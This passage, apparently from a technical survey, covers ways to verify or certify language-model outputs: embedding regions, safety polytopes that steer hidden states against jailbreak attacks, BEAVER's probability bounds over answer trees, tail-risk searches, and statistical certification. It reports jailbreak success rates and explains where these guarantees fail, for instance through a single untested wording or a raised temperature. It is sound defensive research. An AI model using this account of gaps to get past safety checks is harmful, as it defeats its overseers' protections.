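Frias examined a check of this type in a deployed system. It compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, which had similarities from 0.832 to 0.9997. One of them, with a similarity of 0.9608, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into one to administer it. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because 15 faithful rewrites scored within the same range, between 0.869 and 0.993. Even thresholds tuned on the test data gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on changed and faithful rewrites) of less than 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. The check did worst on rewrites that turned "must" into "should" or altered a quantity.

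The cause seems to be word overlap. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's examples, a reversal and its original shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while a full restatement and its original shared about 6%. Every one of these reversals scored higher than every one of these restatements in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task.

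To separate wording from meaning, Frias built four variants of each original, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning and high or low word overlap. Encoders were compared by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen variant with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen one with the opposite meaning, so 0.5 is chance. Among variants with equally high overlap, the two best encoders reached between 0.79 and 0.90, while the encoder in the deployed system stayed near 0.5. These figures are rough because each group contains only ten pairs per task and a single annotator supplied the labels. The 95% confidence interval for the best result, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

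Adeola's test compares a copy that keeps nearly every word with a rewrite that changes most of them. Its result of 99.58% therefore shows that wording affects the distance between embeddings more than facts do, not that facts have no effect on the embedding.

A larger collection of matched texts supports the same conclusion. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, took pairs of nearly identical Wikipedia sentences from before and after an editor changed a fact. They paraphrased each sentence by translating it into German and back, then compared the paraphrase with both members of the pair. Plain cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence first for only 1.2% of 3,932 paraphrases. This is a very poor result for finding contradictions, which was their aim, but a good one for an output set, because the agreeing sentence was almost always at least as close to the paraphrase as the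 contradicting one, the reverse of what Adeola found. The agreeing sentence does have a small advantage in wording, since Banerjee and Usbeck kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalised name.

A ball around each paraphrase could thus separate most of these pairs if somebody chose each radius separately, but a verifier needs the radius in advance. In Frias's data, the best threshold for texts with high overlap differed from the best one for texts with low overlap by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and the task. Frias also fitted a rule that accounts for overlap and tested it on two other sets of texts. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. Output sets have the same problem, because a model may give a wrong answer in exactly the words of the reference or a right one in entirely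 different words.

Part of the problem is that distance gives every coordinate of the embedding equal weight. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared several ways of getting a sentence vector from the same encoder. For the encoder Electra, the average of the token vectors was almost at right angles to the vector of a special token that represents the whole sentence, which normally suggests unrelated texts. Yet the two vectors did about equally well on tests of grammar and meaning, and a network that had learned to recognise phrase structure from one could recognise it from the other. Nastase and Merlo conclude that the information is in weighted combinations of coordinates, which cosine similarity does not reveal.

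A region can separate correct answers from false ones even when no ball around the reference answer can. Suppose a made-up encoder has two coordinates, the first reflecting the wording and the second the fact. The reference is at (0, 0), a faithful rewording is at (3, 0), and a copy altered to be false is at (0, 0.5). The false copy is six times closer to the reference than the rewording is, so any ball around the reference that contains the rewording also contains the false copy. But the region where the second coordinate is between −0.25 and 0.25 contains both correct answers and excludes the false one.

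The coordinates of real encoders have no labels, so someone has to learn such a condition from examples. Finding one that fits the examples is easy, because in a space of 320 dimensions, the size of Adeola's embeddings, a flat boundary can split 321 points in any way unless they all lie on one hyperplane. A learned region is useful only if it also works on texts that were not used to fit it.

### An encoder that reads the question

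Hoche and colleagues keep the ball but change the encoder. The sentences "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" and "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868" give the same answer to the question of where she was born, but different answers to the question of when. Their encoder therefore reads the question x together with the answer y and returns a vector E(x, y) of length 1. Two answers count as equivalent if the inner product of their vectors exceeds 0.5, so for a fixed reference the output set is

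Y(x) = {y : E(x, y) · E(x, y\*) > 0.5}.

This is a ball whose position depends on the prompt, as the output set for a factual question should.

To train the encoder, they sampled many answers to factual questions from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and a second model marked each one right or wrong. Each training example consists of two right answers, a and b, and a wrong answer c to the same question. The loss is

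max(0, E(x, a) · E(x, c) − E(x, a) · E(x, b) + 0.2),

which is zero once the right pair is more similar than the mixed pair by at least 0.2. Since all three answers concern the same question, the encoder cannot succeed by recognising the topic.

They then used the encoder to flag questions that a model had probably answered wrongly, by measuring how much its sampled answers disagreed. Averaged over 18 combinations of models and datasets not used in training, this method had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. When they retrained the encoder without the question, the AUROC was still 0.742, so most of the improvement came from the training examples.

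A proof about Y(x) would show that the answers stay within 60 degrees of the reference. We can learn little from these experiments about how many wrong answers lie in that region, because they measure whether disagreement predicts errors, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The training examples are all replies to factual questions with a known answer, so they don't show where the encoder would place a refusal, an essay, or a reply that gives the right fact followed by a false one.

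### Excluding contradictions

An output set can also consist of everything that does not contradict the reference. Cosine similarity cannot express contradiction directly. "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" and a paraphrase of it both contradict "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010". If high similarity meant contradiction, the first sentence and its paraphrase would both have to lie close to the 1,400 sentence and therefore to each other, so they would count as contradicting each other even though they mean the same thing. Using large distance to mean contradiction avoids this problem, because two points can both be far from a third and still coincide.

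Banerjee and Usbeck use this in MOLDCAST. A network describes each text by n slots. Slot i holds a commitment aᵢ between 0 and 1, which indicates whether the text addresses whatever the slot stands for, and a value vᵢ. The clash between a reference and an answer is

clash(y\*, y) = (1/n) × Σ aᵢ\* aᵢ ‖vᵢ\* − vᵢ‖²,

where the starred quantities belong to the reference. It is large only if both texts commit to a slot and fill it differently. With a single slot that holds one number, multiplying out the square gives

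a\*a(v\* − v)² = a\* × (av²) + a\*v\*² × a − 2a\*v\* × (av).

The first factor in every term depends only on the reference, so for a fixed reference the clash is a weighted sum of av², a and av, which describe the answer. A developer could therefore require the clash to stay below some limit, which would again be a single linear inequality, though in a different space. Correct answers could pass however much their wording differed from the reference. Irrelevant answers and "I don't know" would probably pass too, because they contradict nothing, so the specification would need a second condition requiring relevance.

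The trained model falls short of this ideal. Banerjee and Usbeck add the clash to the cosine similarity and rank sentences by the total. On the Wikipedia pairs, the contradicting sentence outscored the agreeing one for 39.9% of paraphrases, compared with 12.1% for SparseCL, an earlier method. The agreeing sentence still scored higher in most cases, but cosine similarity favors it, so the figure does not directly measure how well the clash would work as an output set.

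The model learned something narrower than contradiction. Its slots behave like copies of one another, and every slot commits on every text, so the option for texts that do not address a topic is never used. The slot values mostly identify which numbers appear in a sentence. They do not reflect the size of those numbers, so 6 conflicts with 7 as strongly as with 90. If the reference is 1,250, an output set built this way would treat "about 1,200" as just as wrong as "9,000". Sensitivity to changed numbers suits the Wikipedia test, in which 61% of the edits change a number and only 1% add or remove a negation.

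On older benchmarks, the shortcut was instead the style of the contradictions, which language models had written. When Banerjee and Usbeck replaced the learned representation of each query with an average one, so that the clash no longer depended on the query, MOLDCAST kept 79% to 95% of its improvement over cosine similarity. An output set trained on such data could reject answers because of their style.

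### Half-spaces inside the model

All the regions so far need a second network to produce the embedding. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, avoid this by using the hidden state h of the language model itself, the vector that one of its layers computes at the latest token. A small added layer g turns h into a list of features, and the Safety Polytope is the region

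S = {h : φₖ · g(h) ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K}.

Each of the K inequalities defines a half-space in feature space, with a direction φₖ and a limit ξₖ. A text counts as safe if it satisfies all K inequalities.

The planes come from texts that people or tests have labelled safe or unsafe. A safe text adds

Σ max(0, κ + φₖ · g(h) − ξₖ)

to the training loss, where the sum runs over all K planes and κ is a safety margin. An unsafe text adds

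max(0, κ − φ_z · g(h) + ξ_z),

where z is the one plane that the algorithm assigns to it. Suppose that κ = 1 and ξ = 3. A safe text with a score φ · g(h) of 1 adds nothing, and one with a score of 2.5 adds 0.5 because it is too close to the plane. An unsafe text with a score of 2.5 adds 1.5, and one with a score of 5 adds nothing. Safe texts must therefore stay inside every plane, but an unsafe text only has to cross one. Two further terms keep the features sparse and the planes' directions small.

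The system checks the model's hidden state before each token. If the state lies outside the polytope, the system looks for the nearest vector inside and continues from there. Chen and colleagues tested this steering against nine kinds of attack meant to elicit harmful answers. The training data for each model included examples of the three most effective attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without steering | With steering | Accuracy of the polytope's safe/unsafe labels |
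|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 91.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 84.0% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. This is an impressive defence. However, Ministral often produced incoherent text under attack, which is harmless but is not a refusal.

If the polytope were the output set and steering always found a point inside it, every hidden state at that layer would satisfy the inequalities by construction, leaving nothing to prove. In practice the system takes only a few optimisation steps, so it may not always reach the polytope. Even if it did, the guarantee would apply only to vectors. The polytope mislabels about one text in ten, or one in six for Qwen2, so some harmful texts lie inside it. Chen and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. They point out that existing theory on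 how many examples it takes to learn a polytope depends on assumptions that are hard to check for language models.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) made the regions simpler and more accurate. It fitted a separate polytope for each of 14 categories of harm and replaced the layer g with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each hidden state with a few active features. Two planes were then enough for 12 of the 14 categories. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 99.0% across the categories reported.

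They also tried cones in place of half-spaces. A cone marks a point as unsafe if the direction from the cone's tip to the point is within an angle α of the cone's axis. At α = 90 degrees, the cone becomes a half-space. With one model for all categories, cones labelled 95.6% of test examples correctly and half-spaces 94.0%. A cone could suit harmful texts that cluster around one direction, but its curved boundary makes verification somewhat less convenient.

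Nearly all these figures come from BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied the training examples. On a separate set of 482 prompts, the older Qwen2 1.5B blocked 82.4% of harmful requests without any polytope. Adding one raised this to 84.1%, but the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 96.5% to 89.3%. Uehara and colleagues did not test prompts designed to evade the planes, or kinds of harm outside the 14 categories.

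The shape of the region affects how it handles such new kinds of harm. A ball around a reference answer excludes everything far from that answer, so unfamiliar text usually fails, even if it is acceptable. A safety polytope includes everything that its planes don't cut off. If the training data had no examples of some type of harmful text, training may not have produced a plane that excludes it. A verifier could then correctly prove that the model's hidden states stay inside the polytope while the model writes that type of text.

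## What can be proved about everything a model might answer to one prompt?

Fixing a single prompt x removes much of the difficulty because a verifier no longer has to propagate a region of inputs through the network. It can run the model normally and read off the exact probability of each next token, which works for models far too large for the verifiers described so far. The goal is to bound r(x), the probability that the model's answer passes the oracle.

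### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers form a tree. Its root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and each path stops at an end marker or at a length limit. In principle, a verifier could visit every finished answer, check it with the oracle and add up the probabilities of those that pass. But there are as many twenty-token answers as twenty-token prompts, far too many to visit. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the tree's size doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a small model has as many possible answers as a large one.

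Models spread their probability very unevenly over the tree. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure this in *LLM Probability Concentration* with the branching factor, the effective number of choices at each token. A model that always chose evenly among three tokens would have a branching factor of 3. They found that training a model to follow instructions and behave safely typically divides the branching factor by two to five, and can lower it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. A 32-token answer would have about 340 effective versions if the factor were 1.2 throughout, and over four billion if it were 2. These measurements ignore the least likely tokens, which together make up a tenth of the probability at each step, so they describe typical answers better than rare failures.

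### How BEAVER computes its bounds

BEAVER, from Wadhwa and colleagues, explores the tree one piece at a time. It stores what it has explored as a token trie, a tree in which answers with the same beginning share a path. The leaves of the trie make up the frontier, which has three parts:

- A, the finished answers that the oracle has accepted
- R, the finished answers that the oracle has rejected
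- U, everything unresolved, meaning unfinished answers and finished ones that the oracle has not yet checked

U starts with only the empty answer. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable answer in U. If the answer is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model on it once (a forward pass) and replaces it in U with all its one-token extensions. If the answer is finished, the oracle checks it and BEAVER moves it to A or R, which takes no forward pass.

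Write μ(s) for the probability of a partial or finished answer s. The bounds are

lower = Σ μ(s) over all s in A,

upper = 1 − Σ μ(s) over all s in R,

and the gap between them is the total probability of U.

Both bounds are sound at every step. Any answer the model could give is either a leaf of the trie or a continuation of exactly one unfinished leaf. If the model is certain to stop eventually, the continuations of an unfinished leaf together have exactly the probability of that leaf. The true r(x) therefore includes all of A, none of R and an unknown part of U. Counting all of U as unacceptable gives the lower bound, and counting all of it as acceptable gives the upper bound. Expanding a leaf only divides its probability among its extensions, so neither bound moves. A verdict from the oracle either raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound.

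A hypothetical model receives the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and begins its answer with "Canberra" (probability 0.70), "Sydney" (0.20) or "It" (0.10). The oracle accepts an answer if the user would conclude from it that the capital is Canberra.

| Step | Answer taken from U | μ | What happens | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | Expand into the three first tokens | 0 | 1 |
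| 2 | Canberra … | 0.70 | Expand: end marker 0.63, comma 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Canberra (finished) | 0.63 | Oracle accepts | 0.63 | 1 |
| 4 | Sydney … | 0.20 | Expand: end marker 0.16, full stop 0.04 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 5 | Sydney (finished) | 0.16 | Oracle rejects | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 6 | It … | 0.10 | Expand: "'s" 0.09, "is" 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 7 | It's … | 0.09 | Expand: "Canberra" 0.072, "Sydney" 0.018 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

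After step 3, the developer knows that the model is right at least 63% of the time. After step 5, the developer also knows that it is right less than 90% of the time. These bounds don't show whether the model meets an 80% requirement. Part of the remaining probability belongs to answers that begin "Sydney." and may include a correction later.

BEAVER stops when no member of U has a probability above a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.08, it would stop here, after five forward passes. But the tolerance applies to each unresolved answer separately, so it does not limit the gap. The five unresolved answers in this example each have a probability below 0.08, but their total probability is 0.21.

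Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial answer per forward pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. BEAVER always expands the most probable partial answer. Because a continuation is never more probable than its beginning, it expands exactly the partial answers whose probability is above the tolerance, and any other method has to expand those as well. Other methods can still be better at reaching a verdict. On 300 prompts about code with the model Qwen3-4B, BEAVER left 143 undecided, while a rule that favours branches where violations have already turned up left 122 undecided but used 30% more passes.

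A model's vocabulary can contain around 150,000 tokens, so at each step BEAVER keeps only the most likely extensions, stopping at 500 or when they cover 99% of the probability, whichever comes first. The discarded extensions could still lead to acceptable answers, so BEAVER adds their probability to the upper bound, which keeps both bounds sound.

### Results for models with up to 70 billion parameters

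Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. The tasks use the oracles described earlier for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each prompt combines a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. The researchers drew the prompts at random from larger collections, so the results also support statistical guarantees about those collections. They limited answers to 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the other two.

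In the BEAVER paper, a prompt is risky if r(x) is below 0.9 and safe otherwise. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER proved risky, proved safe and left undecided.

| Model | Leaked addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
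| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

An email address is short and leaves the model few choices, so BEAVER needed only about 19 forward passes per prompt and decided 94% of the cases. Code took about 1,140 passes per prompt, and BEAVER decided 54% of the cases. Model size made little difference, and BEAVER decided more code prompts for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

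The system takes about two minutes to process a code or toxicity prompt. It can handle 32 prompts at once, so 300 prompts take less than 25 minutes on one high-end graphics processor (two for the largest model). For toxicity, 73% of the time is spent on the oracle, which has to score every partial answer.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete answers at random. For each new answer, this verifier adds the answer's exact probability to the lower bound if the answer meets the constraint and subtracts it from the upper bound if it doesn't, so its bounds are also sound. BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky on code, and on toxicity it proved 7.6 times as many with less than a quarter of the forward passes. Random sampling is inefficient because each draw requires generating a whole answer, and repeated answers don't tighten the bounds. But part of the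 advantage on toxicity probably comes from BEAVER's ability to reject a toxic beginning along with all its continuations, whereas the sampling verifier subtracts only the probability of the one finished answer it drew.

The comparison also leaves out the method most developers would use, which is to sample some answers and accept a small chance of error. If 14 of 20 sampled answers were toxic, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would put r(x) below 0.55, far from the 0.9 that counts as safe. This would take at most 640 forward passes, compared with BEAVER's average of about 540 for toxicity. For obviously risky prompts, BEAVER therefore provides certainty but saves little computation.

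Certainty would be most valuable for showing that a model almost never fails, but this is also what BEAVER has the most trouble proving. To prove that r(x) is at least 0.99, it can leave at most 1% of the probability unresolved. For code and toxicity, the tokens it discarded to save time held about 2% of the probability on average, so with these settings it often could not have proved this bound even for a model that never fails.

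### Directions in embedding space as a guide to the search

BEAVER starts with the most likely answers, so it is slow to find very rare failures, which can still matter for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always picked its most likely token, but sampling 10,000 answers to each request produced at least one harmful answer for 74%.

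Nazeri and colleagues use the model's hidden states to search for harmful answers. For a given prompt, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in which the hidden state is supposed to move as an answer becomes harmful. They score each partial answer by multiplying its probability by how closely its hidden states align with this direction, with a small bonus that encourages exploration early on. The search expands the partial answer with the highest score. When the oracle judges a partial answer harmful, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops expanding it.

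The total is a lower bound on the probability of harm even if the direction is wrong, because the direction only guides the search. The probabilities come from the model and the verdicts from the oracle. A useless direction would waste forward passes and might leave the bound at zero.

They tried this on four prompts, most of them requests for help with something dangerous or illegal, with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens for each combination of settings. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its confidence intervals ran from 0 to an upper limit between 0.04 and 0.28. The guided search found harmful answers with nearly every setting, and its lower bounds ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to about 10⁻⁶. A failure rate of one in a million is relevant to a service that answers a billion queries a day. A developer learns almost nothing from a bound of 10⁻³⁴, since every string has some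 probability. Even the highest of these bounds is consistent with a true rate thousands of times higher.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of this method on 50 prompts per task, with a budget based on the number of forward passes BEAVER had used. The method proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did in every comparison. The largest difference was for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, with 20 prompts against BEAVER's 47. The method cannot prove any prompt safe, because it has no upper bound on harm. However, prompts counted as risky if violations exceeded 10%, a threshold that suits a search that starts with the most likely answers. The test doesn't show which method is better at finding failures that occur once in a million answers.

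Angell and colleagues use a similar direction for a different purpose. They add it to the hidden states to create a steered model q that gives harmful answers much more often than the original model p. They sample answers from q and average

h(y) × p(y | x) / q(y | x),

where h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.02 in the steered one, it counts as 0.005 each time it appears. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be too high or too low. If the steered model rarely produces one kind of harmful answer, a typical run will miss it and give a figure that is too low. The lower bound of Nazeri and colleagues is usually much further from the truth, but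 it can never be too high.

These methods suggest using embeddings to guide the search for violations rather than to define the output set. If a region of embedding space is the specification, every text it misclassifies makes the guarantee wrong, whereas the same mistakes only slow the search if a direction is used to guide it. A direction could also guide BEAVER, because BEAVER's bounds are sound in whatever order it expands the tree. But the bounds would again depend on the embedding if the verifier used it to decide which branches to ignore, for example by counting a branch as acceptable because its hidden states looked harmless. A good direction can speed up the discovery of violations, but it helps much less in proving that a prompt is safe, because the verifier must still resolve nearly all of the probability.

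### Properties that unfold over the course of an answer

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, turn the tree into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next. Each state represents a partial text and carries whole numbers that measure something about it, such as whether its words lean male or female, how positive it sounds, how easy it is to read or how similar it is to a protected text. A standard program for checking Markov chains can then verify formulas in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The two basic forms are

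P≥ₚ(F φ), "with probability at least p, φ is true at some point", and

P≥ₚ(G φ), "with probability at least p, φ is true throughout".

The program can also calculate the probability itself. Gross and colleagues gave two models the opening words of the novel *Lolita* and calculated the probability that the text would score above 90 for similarity to the original after five more tokens. The probability was 0.06 for Gemma 2B and 0.33 for Gemma 7B.

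For a single answer, these two forms add convenience but no expressive power, because an oracle that reads a finished answer can also examine each of its beginnings. PCTL becomes more powerful when one formula contains another. For example,

P≥₀.₉₅(G (falsehood → P≥₀.₉(F correction)))

requires that, with probability at least 0.95, whenever the model has stated a falsehood it is still at least 90% likely to correct it. This is a condition on the model's probabilities partway through an answer, so no oracle could check it from the text alone. Gross and colleagues tested only formulas without such nesting.

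To keep the chain small, they follow only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping when these cover a share α of the probability or reach a maximum number. Their results are exact only for this truncated process. With α = 0.8 and five generated tokens, the branches they follow may contain as little as 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the probability, and even less if the maximum is reached first. A result of zero for some behavior therefore doesn't show that the full model never does it. The chain can still be large. For Mistral 7B, five generated tokens gave about 255,000 states, and the chain took 13 hours to build and check.

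*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) accounts for the discarded branches. If φ is a property of finished texts, its true probability is at least its probability in the chain, and at most that probability plus the total probability of the discarded branches. BEAVER's bounds are sound for the same reason.

They applied it to a small model that lists the steps for manufacturing a part. The property required each plan to begin with one step that gives the part its basic shape, followed by any steps that remove material and then any finishing steps. One version of the model matched every reference plan in its test set, but the researchers could prove for only 57.6% of the parts that a plan drawn at random would be in the right order at least 90% of the time. A version trained on twice as much data reached 97.1%. The missing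 probability was in branches that the search had discarded. Every complete plan that the search followed was in the right order, so the unproved cases are not known failures.

### Answer length, decoding settings and other limits

The computation BEAVER needs depends on how many partial answers are more probable than the tolerance, and this number grows with the length and variety of the answers. Lowering the tolerance tenfold multiplies the number of forward passes by five to seven. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15 but raised the number of passes from about 220 to about 6,100.

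A limit of 32 tokens allows only a sentence or two, and BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the limit as finished. If later tokens cannot undo a violation, as in the toxicity task, a proof that a prompt is risky also holds for longer answers, but a proof that it is safe does not, because the next token could cause a violation.

Refusals are particularly hard to prove safe because a model can phrase them in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 301 chains of reasoning in which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided to refuse a request for toxic text. BEAVER proved the answer risky after nine of them and safe after one. In the other cases, the probability was spread over many wordings that each fell below the tolerance.

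Longer answers are manageable when the output set is narrow and the model strongly favours a few texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, examine whether models reproduce 50-token passages from their training data with at most five token edits. Their output set is a ball around a reference text, measured by edit distance instead of embeddings. Edit distance suits this property because it concerns wording rather than meaning. The ball is too large to list, since two substitutions alone allow more than 10¹² texts. Cooper and colleagues therefore keep the 20 most likely partial texts at each step and add up the exact probabilities of the finished texts inside the ball, which gives a lower bound on the probability of a near-copy. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model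 produced the exact words with a probability of 0.143, while the lower bound for near-copies was 0.716.

This takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. The search works because the model usually gives each next token of a memorised passage a high probability. For a 50-token passage to have a probability of even 0.001, its tokens must have an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.87. Cooper and colleagues can also compute an upper bound, but it is often loose, so their method is much better at proving that a model copies a passage than at proving that it doesn't.

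The guarantees also depend on the decoding settings. BEAVER's main results apply to sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Wadhwa and colleagues also verified Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, sampling from only the most likely tokens, as a deployed chatbot might. The number of undecided code prompts fell from 144 to 9, mostly because BEAVER could now prove them safe. If the model always picks its most likely token, there is only one answer to check and nothing remains undecided. A company that controls its own settings can benefit from this, but if the weights are public, anyone can raise the temperature, and the proof then no longer applies.

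All methods that compute exact bounds need the model's next-token probabilities. Developers have these for their own models, but outsiders usually can't get enough of them through a commercial interface. The probabilities can also vary slightly from run to run. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same verification, between 3 and 6 of the 300 verdicts changed. Each proof is still correct for the probabilities computed in its run.

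The verdicts also depend on the oracle's cutoff, here the score at which the toxicity classifier rejects a text. In an earlier experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues with 318 prompts, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts proved risky for Llama 3.1 8B from 243 to 201.

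## What can be guaranteed across a whole set of prompts?

A proof about one prompt does not cover its paraphrases. The developer with 1,000 wordings of the passport request could run BEAVER on each in less than an hour and a half, at the speed Wadhwa and colleagues report. But users will also send wordings that aren't on the list.

To cover a whole set of prompts, a developer can draw prompts at random from a distribution, take a vote over the system's answers to randomly altered copies of each prompt, or compare every answer with the predictions of a second model that isn't given the prompt.

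| Method | Prompt set | Output set | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Any distribution that a program can draw from | Whatever an oracle accepts | Distributional, with a confidence level |
| Voting over altered copies | All prompts within a few word substitutions of a given one | One verdict, or one group of answers with the same meaning | Worst-case, apart from sampling error in the vote |
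| Second model | Every possible prompt | Everything except a given text | Worst-case, but for one text at a time |

### Drawing prompts at random

Suppose a developer draws 300 prompts independently from a fixed distribution and samples one answer to each, and the oracle accepts all 300. The model's failure rate may still be above zero. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass this test with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

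The Clopper–Pearson method finds the range of failure rates that fit the result. For 95% confidence, the upper limit is the rate at which so few failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. With no failures in 300 draws, the upper limit p satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/300) ≈ 1.22%.

The other 2.5% sets the lower limit, which is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed. With three failures in 300 draws, the interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

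The interval contains the true failure rate in at least 95% of such experiments, whatever the model and the distribution. The developer doesn't need the model's internal probabilities, so the method also works through a commercial interface. But showing that a failure rate is small requires many draws. With no failures in n draws, the upper limit is roughly 3.7/n, so it takes about 3,700 draws to get below 0.1% and 3.7 million to get below one in a million.

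The result is only as meaningful as the distribution, which is hard to inspect if it exists only as a script that assembles prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore designed Lumos as a programming language for prompt distributions. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes hold pieces of content, such as diseases or whole questions, and whose edges connect related pieces. The program picks a random part of the graph, using weights the programmer chooses, and inserts that part's text into a template. Each run is an independent draw from the same distribution, as the Clopper–Pearson method requires.

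Chaudhary and colleagues show that earlier certifiers fit this scheme. One tests knowledge by drawing questions from a graph of entities and their relations. For example, a path might lead from a drug to the disease it treats and then to a symptom of that disease. The prompt could ask for the symptom without naming the disease, and the output set would be the answers that give that symptom.

Another certifier tests whether a model's responses show bias by changing when the prompt refers to a different group of people. This is a relational property, but it can be checked by sampling, without a product network. Each draw is several prompts that differ only in the group, and it counts as a success if the answers treat the groups alike. The Clopper–Pearson method needs only a yes or no for each draw, however many prompts it contains.

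The main results from Lumos are proofs of bad behavior. Lumos was used to show with high confidence that the vision–language model Qwen-VL responds safely at most 10% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with BEAVER and found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses when prompts are drawn from an adversarial distribution.

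If BEAVER bounds r(x) for each sampled prompt, the developer can compute an interval for the share of prompts that are risky, meaning that more than 10% of the answers break the rule. Sampling one answer per prompt instead gives an interval for the average of r(x), which can be the same for a model that fails rarely on each wording and one that always fails on a few wordings.

In their experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues treat all pairs of a request and an adversarial system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) as equally likely. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts are risky for each of the five models. For insecure code, the lower limit is at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. The lower limits for toxicity vary more between models, at 14% and 26% for the two Qwen3 models and 83% to 90% for the other three. At 99% confidence, each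 limit falls by only one or two percentage points.

These are lower limits because undecided prompts count as not risky. An upper limit requires counting the prompts that BEAVER proved safe. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, applying the Clopper–Pearson method to both the 54 risky and the 142 safe prompts shows that between 14% and 58% of the distribution is risky. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 104 undecided prompts, so tightening the bounds on each prompt would help much more than drawing more prompts.

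Sampling may not have been necessary. There are 50 toxicity requests with at most 200 system prompts each, so the distribution contains at most 10,000 prompts. BEAVER could process all of them in about 14 hours, which would eliminate the sampling error.

### What a sample cannot rule out

Suppose the model always complies with exactly one of the 1,000 wordings of the passport request and always refuses the others. A sample of 300 draws misses the bad wording 74% of the time. When it does, the developer reports a failure rate of at most 1.22%. That bound is correct, since the actual rate is 0.1%, but anyone who sends the bad wording gets help every time.

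The guarantee can also fail for ordinary users if their prompts follow a different distribution from the developer's. Suppose that no prompt is more than c times as likely among users as in the developer's distribution. Each failing prompt then contributes at most c times as much to the failure rate, so

failure rate among users ≤ c × failure rate in the developer's distribution.

With an upper limit of 1.22%, this gives a limit of 12.2% for c = 10. For c = 82, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. If an attacker always sends the same one of 1,000 wordings, c is 1,000.

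Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical certification the strongest guarantee attainable in real-world deployments. They may be right for properties as varied as theirs. Worst-case guarantees are possible for narrower properties, but the developer has to modify the system so that no permitted change to the prompt can have much effect.

### Voting over altered copies

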